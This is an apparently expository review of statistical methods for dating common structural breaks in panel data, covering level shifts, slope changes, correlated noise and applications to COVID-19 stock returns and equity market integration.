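Qian and Su (2016), in *Shrinkage estimation of common breaks in panel data models*, use an adaptive group version of the fused lasso. "Group" means that all the coefficients in a period change together or not at all. "Adaptive" means that a preliminary estimate sets the weights, so that changes are penalized less where the coefficients already seem to jump than where they seem constant. They prove that the method finds the correct number of breaks with probability approaching one and dates them consistently. Applying it to 88 countries and regions from 1973 to 2012,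 they find several breaks in the effect of foreign investment on growth.

Boldea and Hall list several advantages of the method over sequential testing: it works with a fixed number of periods, allows breaks in adjacent periods, and permits past values of the outcome among the explanatory variables. They expect dynamic programming to be faster, though, if the breaks are well separated. *Multiple Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panel Data* (2022), which develops such a least-squares alternative, attributes the limited use of lasso methods in applied work to their complexity. The analyst has to set tuning parameters, such as the strength of the penalty, and choosing them from the data takes a lot of computation.

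Qian and Su's estimator and the standard xtbreak model also differ from Bai's in assuming that a change in a coefficient is the same size for all the countries or firms. If half the series rise at the break and half fall by the same amount, the shared coefficient averages the two and shows no change. Bai's criterion squares each series' jump separately, so jumps in opposite directions don't cancel.

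### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work extends the lasso to panels in which each series has its own coefficients. *On Detecting Multiple Simultaneous Change-points in High Dimensional Non-Stationary Time Series* (Song, 2026) applies the adaptive group penalty across series, so that at each date either all of them may change or none does. The noise can be correlated over time. Song derives how large the jumps must be, on average across the series, for the method to recover every date. The jumps must be larger when the record is shorter or the breaks are closer together. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (Kaddoura, 2026) penalises changes in slope instead of level, and so estimates dates at which a path bends.

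For panels in which a few underlying factors drive all the series, *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) shows that quasi-maximum likelihood can find several break dates exactly, with probability approaching one. Much of the earlier work on these models established only that the estimated break fraction was consistent.

The most useful recent comparison is *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (Maeng, Wang and Fryzlewicz, 2026), which tests ten methods on simulated panels, including some with 500 series and five breaks. One approach squares each series' change in mean and adds the results, which is equivalent to Bai's criterion. Another uses only the series with the largest change. The paper's own method, BUHDA, starts from short segments and repeatedly merges the most similar neighbours, using both measures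 to judge similarity.

The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each method found the correct number of breaks. The adjusted Rand index, in brackets, measures how well the estimated segments match the true ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. The total jump differs between columns, so methods can only be compared fairly within a column.

| Series that change at each break | Sum of squares | Largest difference | BUHDA |
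|---|---|---|---|
| 350 of 500 | 100 (0.99) | 0 (0.39) | 79 (0.84) |
| 22 of 500 | 99 (0.98) | 10 (0.69) | 92 (0.85) |
| 2 of 500 | 48 (0.85) | 86 (0.95) | 94 (0.86) |
| Varies from break to break | 39 (0.84) | 4 (0.68) | 82 (0.83) |

The sum of squares did well even when only 22 of the 500 series changed (about the square root of 500). It was much worse at counting breaks when only two changed, because noise from the other 498 hid the jump. BUHDA counted breaks best when the number of affected series varied, but its segments matched the true ones no better than those from the sum of squares. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that methods that build up from short segments tend to locate breaks less precisely. Their results therefore favor the older sum-of-squares criterion for dating a break that most series share.

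The number of breaks in real data can be unclear. In monthly house prices for 32 London boroughs from 1995 to 2025, BUHDA found five breaks, while one competing method found six and another found two.

### A few short series

For a panel of perhaps five series and 30 periods, Bai's summed least squares is the most suitable of these estimators. It needs no tuning parameter, allows each series its own jump, and can consider a break close to the end of the record. With 30 periods, there are only 406 ways to place two breaks and 3,654 ways to place three, so the analyst can try them all. The lasso and xtbreak address problems that such a panel doesn't have, and xtbreak's theory assumes far more data.

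Weights are worth using if the series clearly differ in how noisy they are, but they are hard to estimate from short records. With ten periods and normal noise, an estimated variance has a standard deviation of about half its true value, so a series can receive a large weight by chance. If the noise is mainly measurement error and the size of that error is known from another source, it is better to base the weights on that. Quasi-maximum likelihood is a poor choice near the ends of a short record. A break date at the edge leaves a single observation on one side, with an estimated variance of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the method would always choose such a date unless the analyst excluded it.

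In Bai's simulations with five series, the 90% confidence interval for the break date contained the true date only 83% of the time, even with 100 periods. In a short record, the distribution of the error also depends on where the break falls, so the standard interval multipliers of 7, 11 and 20 are less accurate. An analyst can instead simulate many panels of the same length, using the estimated jumps and noise, and measure how widely the estimated dates vary. Because the estimated jumps tend to be too large when the data contain little information about the break, the simulations should also include runs with smaller jumps.

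## Does pooling help as much when the break is a change of slope?

Pooling helps less when the slope changes than when the mean jumps. With N independent and equally informative series, the interval for the date of a shared slope change narrows by a factor of √N, compared with N for a jump, so halving it takes four series instead of two. However, a longer record narrows the interval for a slope change but not for a jump.

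### Where two lines cross

Suppose a series follows one straight line up to k0 and a steeper one afterwards, and the lines meet at k0. The bent line that Epoch AI fitted is an example. δ is now the change in slope per period, and σ is still the standard deviation of the noise. If δ is 0.1σ, the new line is only 0.1σ above the extension of the old one after one period, but 5σ above it after fifty. An analyst therefore can't tell which line the observations next to the break belong to.

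When the break is a change of slope, its date is where the lines before and after it cross, so someone who knew both lines exactly would know the date exactly. Every observation helps to estimate one of the lines, and so helps to date the break. A level shift can't be dated this way, even if both means are known exactly, because two horizontal lines never cross.

Deriving the variance of the estimated break date takes three steps for a single series with independent noise. Let n be the number of evenly spaced observations and L the share of them before the break.

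1. Fit a separate line on each side. At the end of a line through m points, the fitted value has a variance of about 4σ²/m. The line's average height contributes σ²/m and its slope contributes 3σ²/m.
2. The true gap between the lines at k0 is zero. The estimated gap has variance 4σ²/(nL) + 4σ²/(n(1 − L)), which simplifies to 4σ²/(nL(1 − L)).
3. The lines separate by δ per period, so an error of g in the gap moves the crossing by g/δ periods. Dividing the variance of the gap by δ² gives the variance of the date:

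4σ² / (nL(1 − L)δ²).

Perron and Zhu (2005), in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*, derive the distribution of the estimated date for slope changes of this kind. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2017), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, extend the theory to several series. They note that their result agrees with Perron and Zhu's when there is one series with one break, the case in which their general expression reduces to the formula above.

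The distribution is normal, which is rare for break dates, and lacks the heavy tails found for level shifts. A 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 100 periods, a bend in the middle and δ equal to 0.1σ, the standard error is 4 periods and the interval is ±7.8 periods. With 400 periods, the interval narrows to ±3.9 periods.

In Perron and Zhu's terms, the error in the break fraction shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/2) when the noise is stationary. The error in periods is T times as large, so it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), and the estimated date itself is consistent. Going from quarterly to monthly data also narrows the interval by a factor of 1.7 in calendar time, because it triples n, if the noise in neighbouring months is independent.

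Where the break falls in the record matters more for a bend than for a jump. If 90% of the record comes before the bend, the standard error is 1.7 times what it would be if the bend were in the middle. Bai's panel estimator can date a jump from a single observation after it, but one observation after a bend isn't enough to distinguish an early, gentle change of slope from a late, steep one.

The formula also shows how clear a bend must be for its estimated date to be useful. For a bend in the middle of the record, the standard error of the date is about 0.29T/t, where t is the estimated slope change divided by its own standard error. When t is 2, which many analysts would call significant, the 95% interval covers more than half the record. The normal approximation behind that interval is also poor when t is this small, because the crossing is a ratio of two noisy numbers.

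### Four series to halve the interval

When independent series share the date of the bend, their information adds, as it does for jumps. The variance of the pooled date is

4 / (nL(1 − L)D),

where D is again the sum of δ²/σ² over the series, with δ now the change in slope. The width of the interval is proportional to 1/√D for a bend and to 1/D for a jump.

The table compares 95% intervals for the two kinds of break. Each level shift equals σ, and each slope change is 0.1σ per period and occurs in the middle of 100 periods.

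| Series | Level shift | Share of one-series width | Slope change | Share of one-series width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±11 periods | 100% | ±7.8 periods | 100% |
| 4 | ±2.75 | 25% | ±3.9 | 50% |
| 9 | ±1.2 | 11% | ±2.6 | 33% |
| 16 | ±0.7 | 6% | ±2.0 | 25% |

The difference comes from how quickly a wrong date worsens the fit. For a jump, moving the date ℓ periods from the true one raises the expected squared error, and the ratio of this increase to the standard deviation of the random part grows with √ℓ. For a bend, the expected increase is proportional to ℓ² and the standard deviation to ℓ, so the ratio grows with ℓ. Pooling N series multiplies the ratio by √N in both cases, so the distance needed to reach a given ratio shrinks by a factor of N for a jump but only √N for a bend.

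When the break is a change of slope, the accuracy of the estimated date depends on the total number of observations across all series. Four series of 100 periods give as accurate a date as one series of 400 periods, if the noise, the slope change and the relative position of the break are the same. Pooling has no special advantage over a longer record, but an analyst can often find more series when more history is unavailable.

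Averaging separately estimated dates is also less of a problem when the break is a change of slope, because the error curve is close to a smooth parabola near its minimum. If every series bends clearly, an average with weights proportional to δ²/σ² is about as precise as joint estimation. Joint estimation is still safer when some series hardly bend, because the two lines fitted to such a series can cross almost anywhere.

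*Estimating a common deterministic time trend break in large panels* (Kim, 2011) studies the pooled least-squares estimate of the break date when the number of series (N) and the number of time periods (T) are both large. The break can change the intercept, the slope or both. If the noise is independent across series, the pooled estimate converges faster than an estimate from a single series, at a rate that depends on N.

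### Should the two lines meet?

All of this assumes that the lines meet at the break. If the fitted lines may also jump there, the point where they cross no longer determines the date. The analyst must again decide which observations belong to which line, which is hard near the break because the observations there look alike.

Placing the break ℓ periods too late assigns ℓ observations to the wrong line, with errors of δ, 2δ and so on up to ℓδ. Their squares add up to about δ²ℓ³/3. For a jump in the mean, the corresponding total was ℓδ², and the 95% interval ended where it reached 11σ². Applying the same limit here gives a half-width of about

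(33σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

With δ equal to 0.1σ, that is about 15 periods. The formula does not include the length of the record, so allowing for a jump removes the benefit of a longer record, even if no jump happened. In a short record the interval is wider still, because the fitted lines are uncertain. Pooling also helps less. The interval narrows with the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight series instead of one.

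When a series changes slope without a jump in level, but the fitted model allows both, the estimated break dates also cluster in two peaks, one on each side of the true date. Harvey and Leybourne (2013) found this in simulations in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, as Perron and Zhu had before them. A break placed one period off fits almost as well as the true one, so chance usually produces a slightly better fit a few periods earlier or later.

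Forcing the lines to meet misplaces the break if the series also jumps there. With a jump of θ, the lines cross about θ/δ periods away from the break, too early if the jump and the slope change have the same sign. With δ at 0.1σ, a jump of 0.4σ moves the date by 4 periods, which is one standard error in the 100-period example. The estimated gap between the lines also has a standard error of 0.4σ, so the analyst would have little chance of noticing the jump. In a panel, these errors tend to cancel if the jumps are unrelated to the slope changes, but if each series jumps in the same direction as its slope changes, the errors don't cancel and pooling narrows the interval around the wrong date.

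The choice between a joined and a disjoint fit should therefore depend mainly on what the series measures. A joined fit suits a quantity that accumulates, such as a stock whose growth rate changes, because its level should not jump. A disjoint fit is better when the cause of the slope change, or a change in measurement, could also have shifted the level abruptly. With a disjoint fit, a large jump makes the break date easier to find.

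An analyst looking for several bends, rather than several jumps, should estimate all the dates together. Bai's method finds jumps one at a time, but Casini and Perron cite a result by Yang (2017) that this fails for breaks in a linear trend. The single bend that fits the data best may not be at any of the true bends.

### Noise that wanders

When the noise is moderately persistent, the only change to the formula is that the long-run variance replaces σ². If 70% of each period's noise carries over to the next, the interval is 2.4 times as wide as with independent noise of the same variance.

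Noise with a unit root makes the break harder to date. It follows a random walk, so shocks never fade, and a series can drift away from its trend for long enough to look as if its slope has changed. According to Perron and Zhu's results for joined lines, the error in the break fraction then shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/2), so the error measured in periods grows with √T.

The crossing argument explains why. A longer record provides more points for each line, but it also gives the noise more time to wander. If σ is now the standard deviation of one step of the random walk, the variance of the gap is 2σ²T/15, and the variance of the estimated date is 2σ²T/(15δ²). When δ equals σ, the standard error of the date is 3.7 periods in a record of 100 and 7.3 in a record of 400. Sampling the same years more often doesn't reduce this error.

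Independent series still narrow this interval by √N, but the analyst may do better by taking first differences, the changes from one period to the next. Differencing a random walk leaves independent noise, and it turns a bend into a level shift of size δ. The interval is then ±11σ²/δ² for one series, whatever the length of the record, and it narrows with N. With 100 periods and δ equal to σ, the 95% intervals are:

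| Series | Lines fitted to the levels | Means fitted to the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.2 periods | ±11 periods |
| 4 | ±3.6 | ±2.75 |

So the better method for one series can be the worse one for a panel.

Differencing is a bad choice if the noise is stationary. Harvey and Leybourne show that, for small breaks, the estimated date then falls at the largest one-period movement in the noise. Since analysts seldom know whether their noise is stationary, Harvey and Leybourne propose a compromise, which is to subtract a fraction of the previous observation from each observation. A fraction of 0 gives the levels, and 1 gives the first differences. Their method tries several fractions with every candidate date and keeps the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

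In large samples, this procedure selects the fraction closest to the true persistence of the noise. If the only options are 0 and 1, it wrongly differences the data whenever stationary noise has persistence above 0.5. Adding 0.9 as an option limits this error to persistence above 0.95. The method performed well for both kinds of noise in the paper's simulations.

Unit-root noise makes slope changes harder to detect, as well as harder to date. Baltagi, Kao and Liu (2019), in *Testing for Shifts in a Time Trend Panel Data Model*, study a test for a slope change that is the same in every series. The smallest change it can detect is proportional to 1/(√N × T^(3/2)) with stationary noise, but to 1/(√N × √T) with a unit root. Adding more series (N) therefore helps equally in both cases, but a longer record (T) helps much less with a unit root.

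### Dating joined trends in a system

Qu and Perron's framework for systems of regressions does not cover joined trends. It treats the explanatory variables as given, but the variable that describes a bend (zero up to the break, then 1, 2, 3 and so on) depends on the unknown break date. Kim and colleagues developed a method for this case and applied it to global temperatures and the factors that drive them.

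Each series has its own intercept, slope and slope changes, and the noise may be correlated between series and over time. The method fits all the bent lines together for every candidate set of dates and, like the 1998 system method, chooses the set that minimizes the determinant of the residual covariance matrix. To estimate a common break, the analyst considers only sets in which the dates of that break are equal.

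Fitting the series together lets the analyst use the correlation between them, but the search is long if each series can have its own break date. Two series with one break each over 100 periods have about 10,000 possible pairs of dates. Dating each series separately takes only about 200 fits but may be less precise. If the two series share one date, the joint search takes about 100 fits.

Kim and colleagues simulated pairs of series over 100 periods, with the slope changing midway by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the long-run standard deviation of the noise. These are large changes, and even for a single series the variance formula gives standard errors for the break date of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.27 periods. When the slope changes were very large, the estimated dates often exactly matched the true ones.

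Persistent noise made inference much less reliable. A likelihood ratio test that should have rejected true hypotheses about the break dates in 5% of samples rejected them in up to 50%, and it did worst when the bends were smaller. Tests that corrected for the persistence still rejected true hypotheses too often.

The authors therefore recommend a bootstrap. It removes the fitted trends, models how the remaining noise depends on its previous values, generates artificial noise from that model and adds the trends back. Repeating the estimation on many such samples shows how much the results vary by chance. The bootstrap brought rejection rates close to 5% in every design they tried. An analyst who simulates an interval for a short panel should model the persistence of the noise in the same way.

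## How much of the gain survives when the series move together?

Cross-sectional dependence is correlation between the noise in different series at the same time. It usually reduces the gain from pooling, because shared noise doesn't average out. If every pair of series has a correlation of 0.5 and all the series jump by the same amount, even a thousand of them give a less precise break date than two independent series would. But when the jumps differ, an analyst who takes the correlation into account can sometimes estimate the date more precisely than if the series were independent.

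### How many independent series is a correlated panel worth?

When the series move together, the information about the break date is δ′Σ⁻¹δ instead of D, as in the 1998 system method. Here δ is the list of jumps and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Weighting the errors by Σ⁻¹ discounts movements that the series usually share.

Suppose that N series all jump by δ, that each has a noise variance of σ², and that every pair has a correlation of r. Since the series are interchangeable, the analyst loses nothing by averaging them. The average also jumps by δ, and its noise has a variance of σ²(r + (1 − r)/N). The shared part, r, stays however many series there are, and only the rest averages out. Dividing δ² by this variance gives

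(δ²/σ²) × N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

So the panel is worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent series, which approaches 1/r as N grows.

| Correlation | 2 series | 5 series | 10 series | 100 series | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

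Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a hundred series worth only nine.

For a bend, where the slope changes but the two lines join, δ′Σ⁻¹δ replaces D as it does for a jump, but the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of δ′Σ⁻¹δ. With a correlation of 0.5 between series, pooling four series narrows the interval to 63% of its one-series width for a jump and 79% for a bend. If the four series were independent, it would narrow to 25% and 50%.

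The correlation in these formulas is between the noise terms, so the analyst has to remove the break from each series before measuring the correlation. If two series have independent noise and both jump by 2σ in the middle of the record, their raw correlation is 0.5, all of it due to the break.

### When correlation makes the date more precise

For two series with the same noise variance and jumps of δ₁ and δ₂, the general formula becomes

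δ₁²/σ² + (δ₂ − rδ₁)² / ((1 − r²)σ²).

The first term is the information in the first series alone, and the second is what the other series adds. When noise raises the first series by one unit, it raises the second by r units on average. A jump of exactly rδ₁ in the second series therefore looks like shared noise and adds nothing. A jump of any other size, including zero, adds information.

The table gives the dating information when the first series jumps by σ.

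| Correlation | Second series jumps by σ | Second series jumps by −σ | Second series does not jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 10 | 2.8 |

If two series jump by the same amount in opposite directions, subtracting one from the other doubles the jump and cancels the shared noise. Two such series with a correlation of 0.8 give as precise an estimate of the break date as ten independent ones.

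A series without a break can help in the same way, by revealing the shared noise. Subtracting r times this control series from the first series leaves the jump unchanged and reduces the noise variance from σ² to (1 − r²)σ². When the correlation r is above 0.5, a control series adds more information than a second series with the same jump as the first.

Series A, the invented series from the earlier sections, was 4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8. Least squares dated its break one period too early because the noise in the fifth observation was +2. Suppose a control series with a constant mean of 10 shares most of that noise: 10, 11, 10, 9, 12, 10, 10, 9, 10, 11. Its fifth observation is also 2 above its mean. Subtracting the control from series A, with a coefficient of 1 for simplicity, gives −6, −6, −7, −5, −6, −3, −2, −3, −3, −3. Least squares now picks the true date, period 5, where the sum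 of squared errors is 2.8, compared with 11.3 at period 4 and 10.3 at period 6.

With N series and the same correlation between every pair, the dating information is the sum of two parts:

Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)² / ((1 − r)σ²) + Nδ̄² / ((1 + (N − 1)r)σ²),

where δ̄ is the average jump and the first Σ means the sum over all series. The second part comes from the average jump and can't exceed δ̄²/(rσ²). The first part comes from differences between the jumps, and has no such limit. Ten series with a correlation of 0.5 have dating information of 1.8 if they all jump by σ. If five jump by 0.5σ and five by 1.5σ, they have 6.8.

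### What goes wrong if the analyst ignores the correlation

An analyst who assumes the series are independent will report an interval that is too narrow. The table shows this for ten series that all jump by σ/2. The last column uses the limiting distribution that gives the 7, 11 and 20 multipliers and ignores rounding to whole periods.

| Correlation | Reported 95% interval | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of the reported interval |
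|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.4 periods | ±4.4 periods | 95% |
| 0.1 | ±4.4 | ±8.4 | 85% |
| 0.3 | ±4.4 | ±16 | 68% |
| 0.5 | ±4.4 | ±24 | 58% |

Adding more series makes this worse, because the reported interval keeps shrinking while the correct one hardly changes.

The estimate can also be less precise than it needs to be. Horváth, Hušková and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation of the Time of Change in Panel Data*, study an estimator that doesn't correct for shared noise. For each series, it computes a running total of the deviations from the series' overall mean (a CUSUM, for cumulative sum). It then squares these totals, adds them across the series and picks the period with the largest result. This estimator favors dates nearer the middle of the record than Bai's does, because Bai's divides the same sum by t(T − t) before picking the largest value.

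Their model divides the noise in each series into two parts. One is the series' own noise, with variance σᵢ². The other is a common factor, an unobserved source of variation that affects all the series, multiplied by a loading γᵢ that measures how strongly the series responds to it. If the factor has a variance of 1, the dating information is

(Σδᵢ²)² / (Σδᵢ²σᵢ² + (Σδᵢγᵢ)²).

Without the last term, this is the formula given earlier for adding up error curves without weights. If the jumps are unrelated to the loadings, the products δᵢγᵢ tend to cancel, and the information still grows with the number of series. If series with positive jumps mostly have positive loadings, the last term grows as N² and the information stops growing. In the example with jumps of 0.5σ and 1.5σ, this estimator uses only 2.8 of the 6.8 units of information available.

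In 2011, Kim found the same limit for trend breaks. When the factor loadings are correlated with the changes in intercept and slope, the pooled estimate of the break date converges no faster than an estimate from a single series.

Horváth and colleagues' simulations support their formula, but only for very weak dependence. The simulated panels had 25 to 100 series and 100 to 500 periods, with a loading of 0.03 in every series. Between 94.0% and 97.2% of the scaled errors fell below the theoretical 95th percentile. If each series' own noise has a variance of 1, that loading implies a correlation of only about 0.001 between series.

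Strong dependence can also make a shared shock look like a break. If the common factor stays high for several periods, all the series rise together, and each additional series reflects the same shock rather than providing independent evidence. Horváth and colleagues note that if the loadings stay fixed as the panel grows, an ordinary CUSUM test will eventually indicate a break even when there is none.

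Horváth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting common breaks in the means of high dimensional cross-dependent panels*, developed a test that avoids this problem. It compares the summed squares at each date with their value at a fixed reference point in the record. Shared noise raises both, so the analyst doesn't need to know how strong the noise is. They recommend a reference point 10% or 90% of the way through records of at least 100 periods, and 30% or 70% of the way through shorter ones. They use a bootstrap to get the critical values. In their simulations, the test's false alarm rate stayed closer to the intended level than those of other tests under a wide range of conditions.

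Even this test gains little from extra series when the dependence is strong. It is sure to detect a break only if T × Σδᵢ², divided by the sum of the squared loadings, grows without limit. If typical jumps and loadings stay the same as series are added, the number of series cancels out of this ratio and only a longer record helps.

### Removing the shared noise

Several methods estimate the common factors and remove them, so that the remaining noise is nearly independent across series. Kim (2014), in *Common breaks in time trends for large panel data*, does this for linear trends that break at the same date. He estimates the factors and the break date jointly, either iteratively or by finding the best overall solution. In large samples the two versions are equivalent, and both converge faster than the simple estimator that ignores the factors. He also derives the limiting distributions needed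 for confidence intervals.

In *Common Breaks in Means for Cross-Correlated Fixed-T Panel Data*, Westerlund (2019) handles level shifts by removing the factors and then applying an existing estimator designed for uncorrelated series. He proves that the estimated date is consistent as the number of series grows, even if the number of periods is fixed. The method assumes that the loadings are random and independent of the other random parts of the model.

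Removing a factor can also remove part of the break. If the jumps are exactly proportional to the loadings, the break looks the same as a lasting shift in the factor, so removing the factor removes the whole break. For example, if all the series have the same loading and the same jump, subtracting their average at each date removes both the shared noise and the break. In the two-part formula above, subtracting the average keeps the information from differences between the jumps but loses the information from the average jump. These methods therefore work best when the series react to the break and to the shared noise in different proportions.

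Other methods date a change in the effect of explanatory variables. Here a common factor causes a further problem if it affects both the explanatory variables and the outcome, because ordinary regression then attributes some of the factor's effect to the variables. Baltagi, Feng and Kao (2015), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Panels with Structural Breaks*, use a correction that Pesaran introduced in 2006:

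1. For each period, average the outcome and each explanatory variable across all the series. Each series' own noise largely averages out, so these averages mainly reflect the common factors.
2. Regress each series' outcome and explanatory variables on the averages, and keep the residuals.
3. Apply the usual pooled least-squares search to these residuals, with separate coefficients for each series before and after the candidate date.

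The averages can stand in for the factors only if there are at least as many averages as factors and the loadings don't average out to zero. The proof that the estimated break date is consistent requires many series and many periods.

Baltagi and colleagues first simulated panels without common factors, in which each series' dependence on its own previous value changed slightly. With 20 periods, the estimated break date was exactly right in 8% of samples with one series and 58% with 200. With 50 periods, it was exactly right in 44% of samples with 50 series and almost 90% with 200. The 44% fell to 34% when a quarter of the series had no break.

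They then added a common factor and simulated panels of 10, 50 and 200 series. With the correction, the estimate was exactly right more often as the number of series grew. Without it, adding series did not improve accuracy in a record of 20 periods. It did help in a record of 200 periods, though less than with the correction, and the improvement disappeared when they doubled the factor's average effect on the outcome.

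Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021), in *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, modify this method for short records, such as their panel of 61 stock markets over 38 weeks. ("Interactive effects" are common factors to which each series responds with its own strength.) They average only the explanatory variables, because in their model the average outcome adds no information about the factors. They also assume that the coefficients, and the change in them, are the same for every series.

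The error of the estimated date shrinks in proportion to 1/N, even if the number of periods is fixed. The confidence interval's half-width is a multiple of 1/N, rounded down to whole periods, plus one period. The interval is valid only if each series' own noise is uncorrelated over time, although the common factors may be persistent. In simulations, the method tended to perform well with as few as ten periods, provided there were enough series.

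Karavias and colleagues also dispute Baltagi and colleagues' proof. They write that it relies on the averages recovering the factors both over the whole record and separately after the break, which they show is incorrect. The theoretical support for the earlier estimator is therefore in doubt, but the simulations still suggest that the correction is useful.

Neither method is designed for a simple level shift or a change in a trend's slope. Karavias and colleagues require explanatory variables that still vary across the series after the factors have been removed. A constant or a time trend is the same for every series, so it doesn't qualify.

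### Four or five short series

These methods are designed for large panels:

| Method | What it dates | Panel that the theory requires | Panels simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues, CUSUM | Level shift | Many series and periods | 25–100 series, 100–500 periods |
| Kim, joint estimation | Break in a trend | Large panel | |
| Westerlund | Level shift | Many series, any fixed number of periods | |
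| Baltagi and colleagues | Change in coefficients | Many series and periods | 10–200 series, 20–200 periods |
| Karavias and colleagues | Change in coefficients | Many series, few or many periods | As few as 10 periods |

With five series, the average is a rough measure of the common factor. If the correlation is 0.5, the series' own noise still accounts for a sixth of the noise variance in the average. Removing the average could also discard most of the evidence about the date. If the five jumps are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times σ, the dating information is 1.9, and removing the average would leave only the 0.2 that comes from differences between the jumps.

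The 1998 system method is a better choice for such a panel because it uses the covariance matrix directly and keeps both parts of the information. Casini and Perron describe the gain in precision from estimating a system as substantial. But the correlations are hard to estimate precisely. Five series have ten separate correlations, and with 30 periods an estimate of a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14. Assuming the same correlation for every pair reduces the standard error to about 0.09. A 95% interval for the correlation then runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, so the five series could be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.2 independent ones. An analyst should therefore compute the interval for the break date at several plausible correlations. A bootstrap should draw the residuals of all the series from the same periods to preserve the correlation between them.

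A good control series, one that has no break of its own but is correlated with the series that jumps, may help more than another series with the same break. With a correlation of 0.8, it nearly triples the information that a single series gives about the break date. The weight on the control doesn't have to be exact. If the analyst subtracts 0.6 times the control instead of 0.8 times, the remaining noise variance is 0.40σ² instead of 0.36σ².

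Wrongly assuming that the control has no break is much riskier. If the control jumps by the same amount as the first series, subtracting 0.8 times the control removes 80% of the jump, and the dating information falls from 1 to 0.11. The system method reduces this risk because it can estimate a jump in the control. The extra estimate barely reduces the date's precision in a long record, but makes the date somewhat less certain in a short one.

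## How well have pooled estimates dated real events?

A pooled date estimated from real data can be checked only against independent evidence of when the change happened, and that evidence is often missing or ambiguous. In a simulation, the analyst knows the true break date and can count how often the interval contains it.

Bai and colleagues applied their 1998 method to output growth in France, Germany and Italy, and to growth in US consumption, investment and output. Estima's replication programs search for a break in each European country alone, then in each pair, then in all three, showing how the confidence interval for the break date changes with each added series. Neighbouring economies usually share some of their noise. If the jumps were equal and the noise had a correlation of 0.3 between every two countries, the interval would be 65% as wide with two countries as with one, and 53%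 as wide with three. If the noise were unrelated, those figures would be 50% and 33%. The US series are probably more closely related, because consumption and investment are both parts of output.

Neither application has a known break date to compare with the estimate. A narrow interval therefore shows only that noise is unlikely to have moved the estimate far, under the model's assumption that every series had one abrupt change at the same time.

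The interval doesn't allow for calculation mistakes either. Estima found that the published break dates are one period off because of a programming error. An error of that size would hardly matter for a single series with δ equal to σ, where the 95% interval extends 11 periods on either side. With ten such series, the interval extends only 1.1 periods on either side, so the error is nearly as large as the margin. Differences in convention can also shift the date by one period, since Estima's programs define the break date as the first period after the change, whereas k0 is the last period before it.

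### Stock markets in early 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a better check, because there is a detailed public record of when events happened. Karavias and colleagues related weekly stock returns in their 61 countries to news about the pandemic, measured by changes in cases, deaths, government economic support, and one of three indices of the government's response. They then looked for a date when the effect of this news changed.

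The estimated break came in the week of March 30 to April 5, 2020, with a 95% interval from the week ending March 29 to the week ending April 12. Before the break, returns fell on news of more cases, more deaths or stricter rules, and rose on news of economic support. Afterwards, none of this news had a statistically significant effect. For example, a one-point increase in the index of rule strictness was associated with returns 0.077 percentage points lower before the break and 0.002 points lower after it.

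The estimated break is the point at which markets stopped reacting to news about the pandemic. Unlike the pandemic's arrival, whose timing is well known, that point has no date in any official record. The nearest recorded events are central banks' announcements that they would buy large amounts of bonds.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 19 to March 23 | The S&P 500, an index of US shares, falls 34% |
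| March 11 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |
| March 16 | The US Federal Reserve decides to buy $700 billion of bonds |
| March 18 to 27 | Central banks in Europe, Asia, Australasia and Canada make announcements, and the Federal Reserve makes another |
| March 24 to April 17 | The S&P 500 rises 29% |
| March 30 to April 5 | Estimated break |

In the model, the break date is the last week of the old relationship, so the new one begins on April 6. That is three weeks after the Federal Reserve's first decision and ten days after the last announcement in the table. Even with the earliest break date in the interval, the new relationship would begin on March 30, after all the announcements.

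This order of events fits the explanation that central banks calmed investors, but Karavias and colleagues offer it only as speculation. They looked for a cause after estimating the date, and they acknowledge that other factors may have lifted share prices. The announcements were spread over nearly two weeks, which is too long to confirm a break in one particular week. The public record therefore supports the estimate to within a few weeks, which is less precise than the interval suggests. Choosing the date from the news instead would not have been straightforward, since three earlier studies split the period at major events and none of their dates matches the estimated one.

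Readers can't tell from the published interval how much pooling 61 markets helped, because the formula allows nothing shorter than one week on each side. Before rounding, the half-width could have been anything below one week. The unrounded half-width for a typical single market would be 61 times as large, which could be anything from a few days to more than the whole 38-week record.

Karavias and colleagues got the same break date and interval with each of the three indices of government response. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the indices are highly correlated with one another (0.95 to 0.98).

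### When the cause comes earlier

Emerging stock markets seem to offer a cleaner test, because governments announce when they open these markets to foreign investors. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine (2002) modelled several financial series together and searched for a common break. They describe the dates as accurately estimated, but most fell after the official reforms.

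Their explanation is that liberalization and integration are different events. A government liberalizes a market by changing the rules, but the market becomes integrated with the rest of the world only when foreign investors act on the change. A reform that looks comprehensive may have little effect if no foreign money arrives.

The direction of the gaps supports this explanation, because noise alone should put about as many estimates before the reforms as after them. However, the explanation also makes the official dates less useful as a check, because an analyst can attribute any late estimate to slow integration instead of counting it against the method. A better test would be whether foreign investment rose at the estimated dates.

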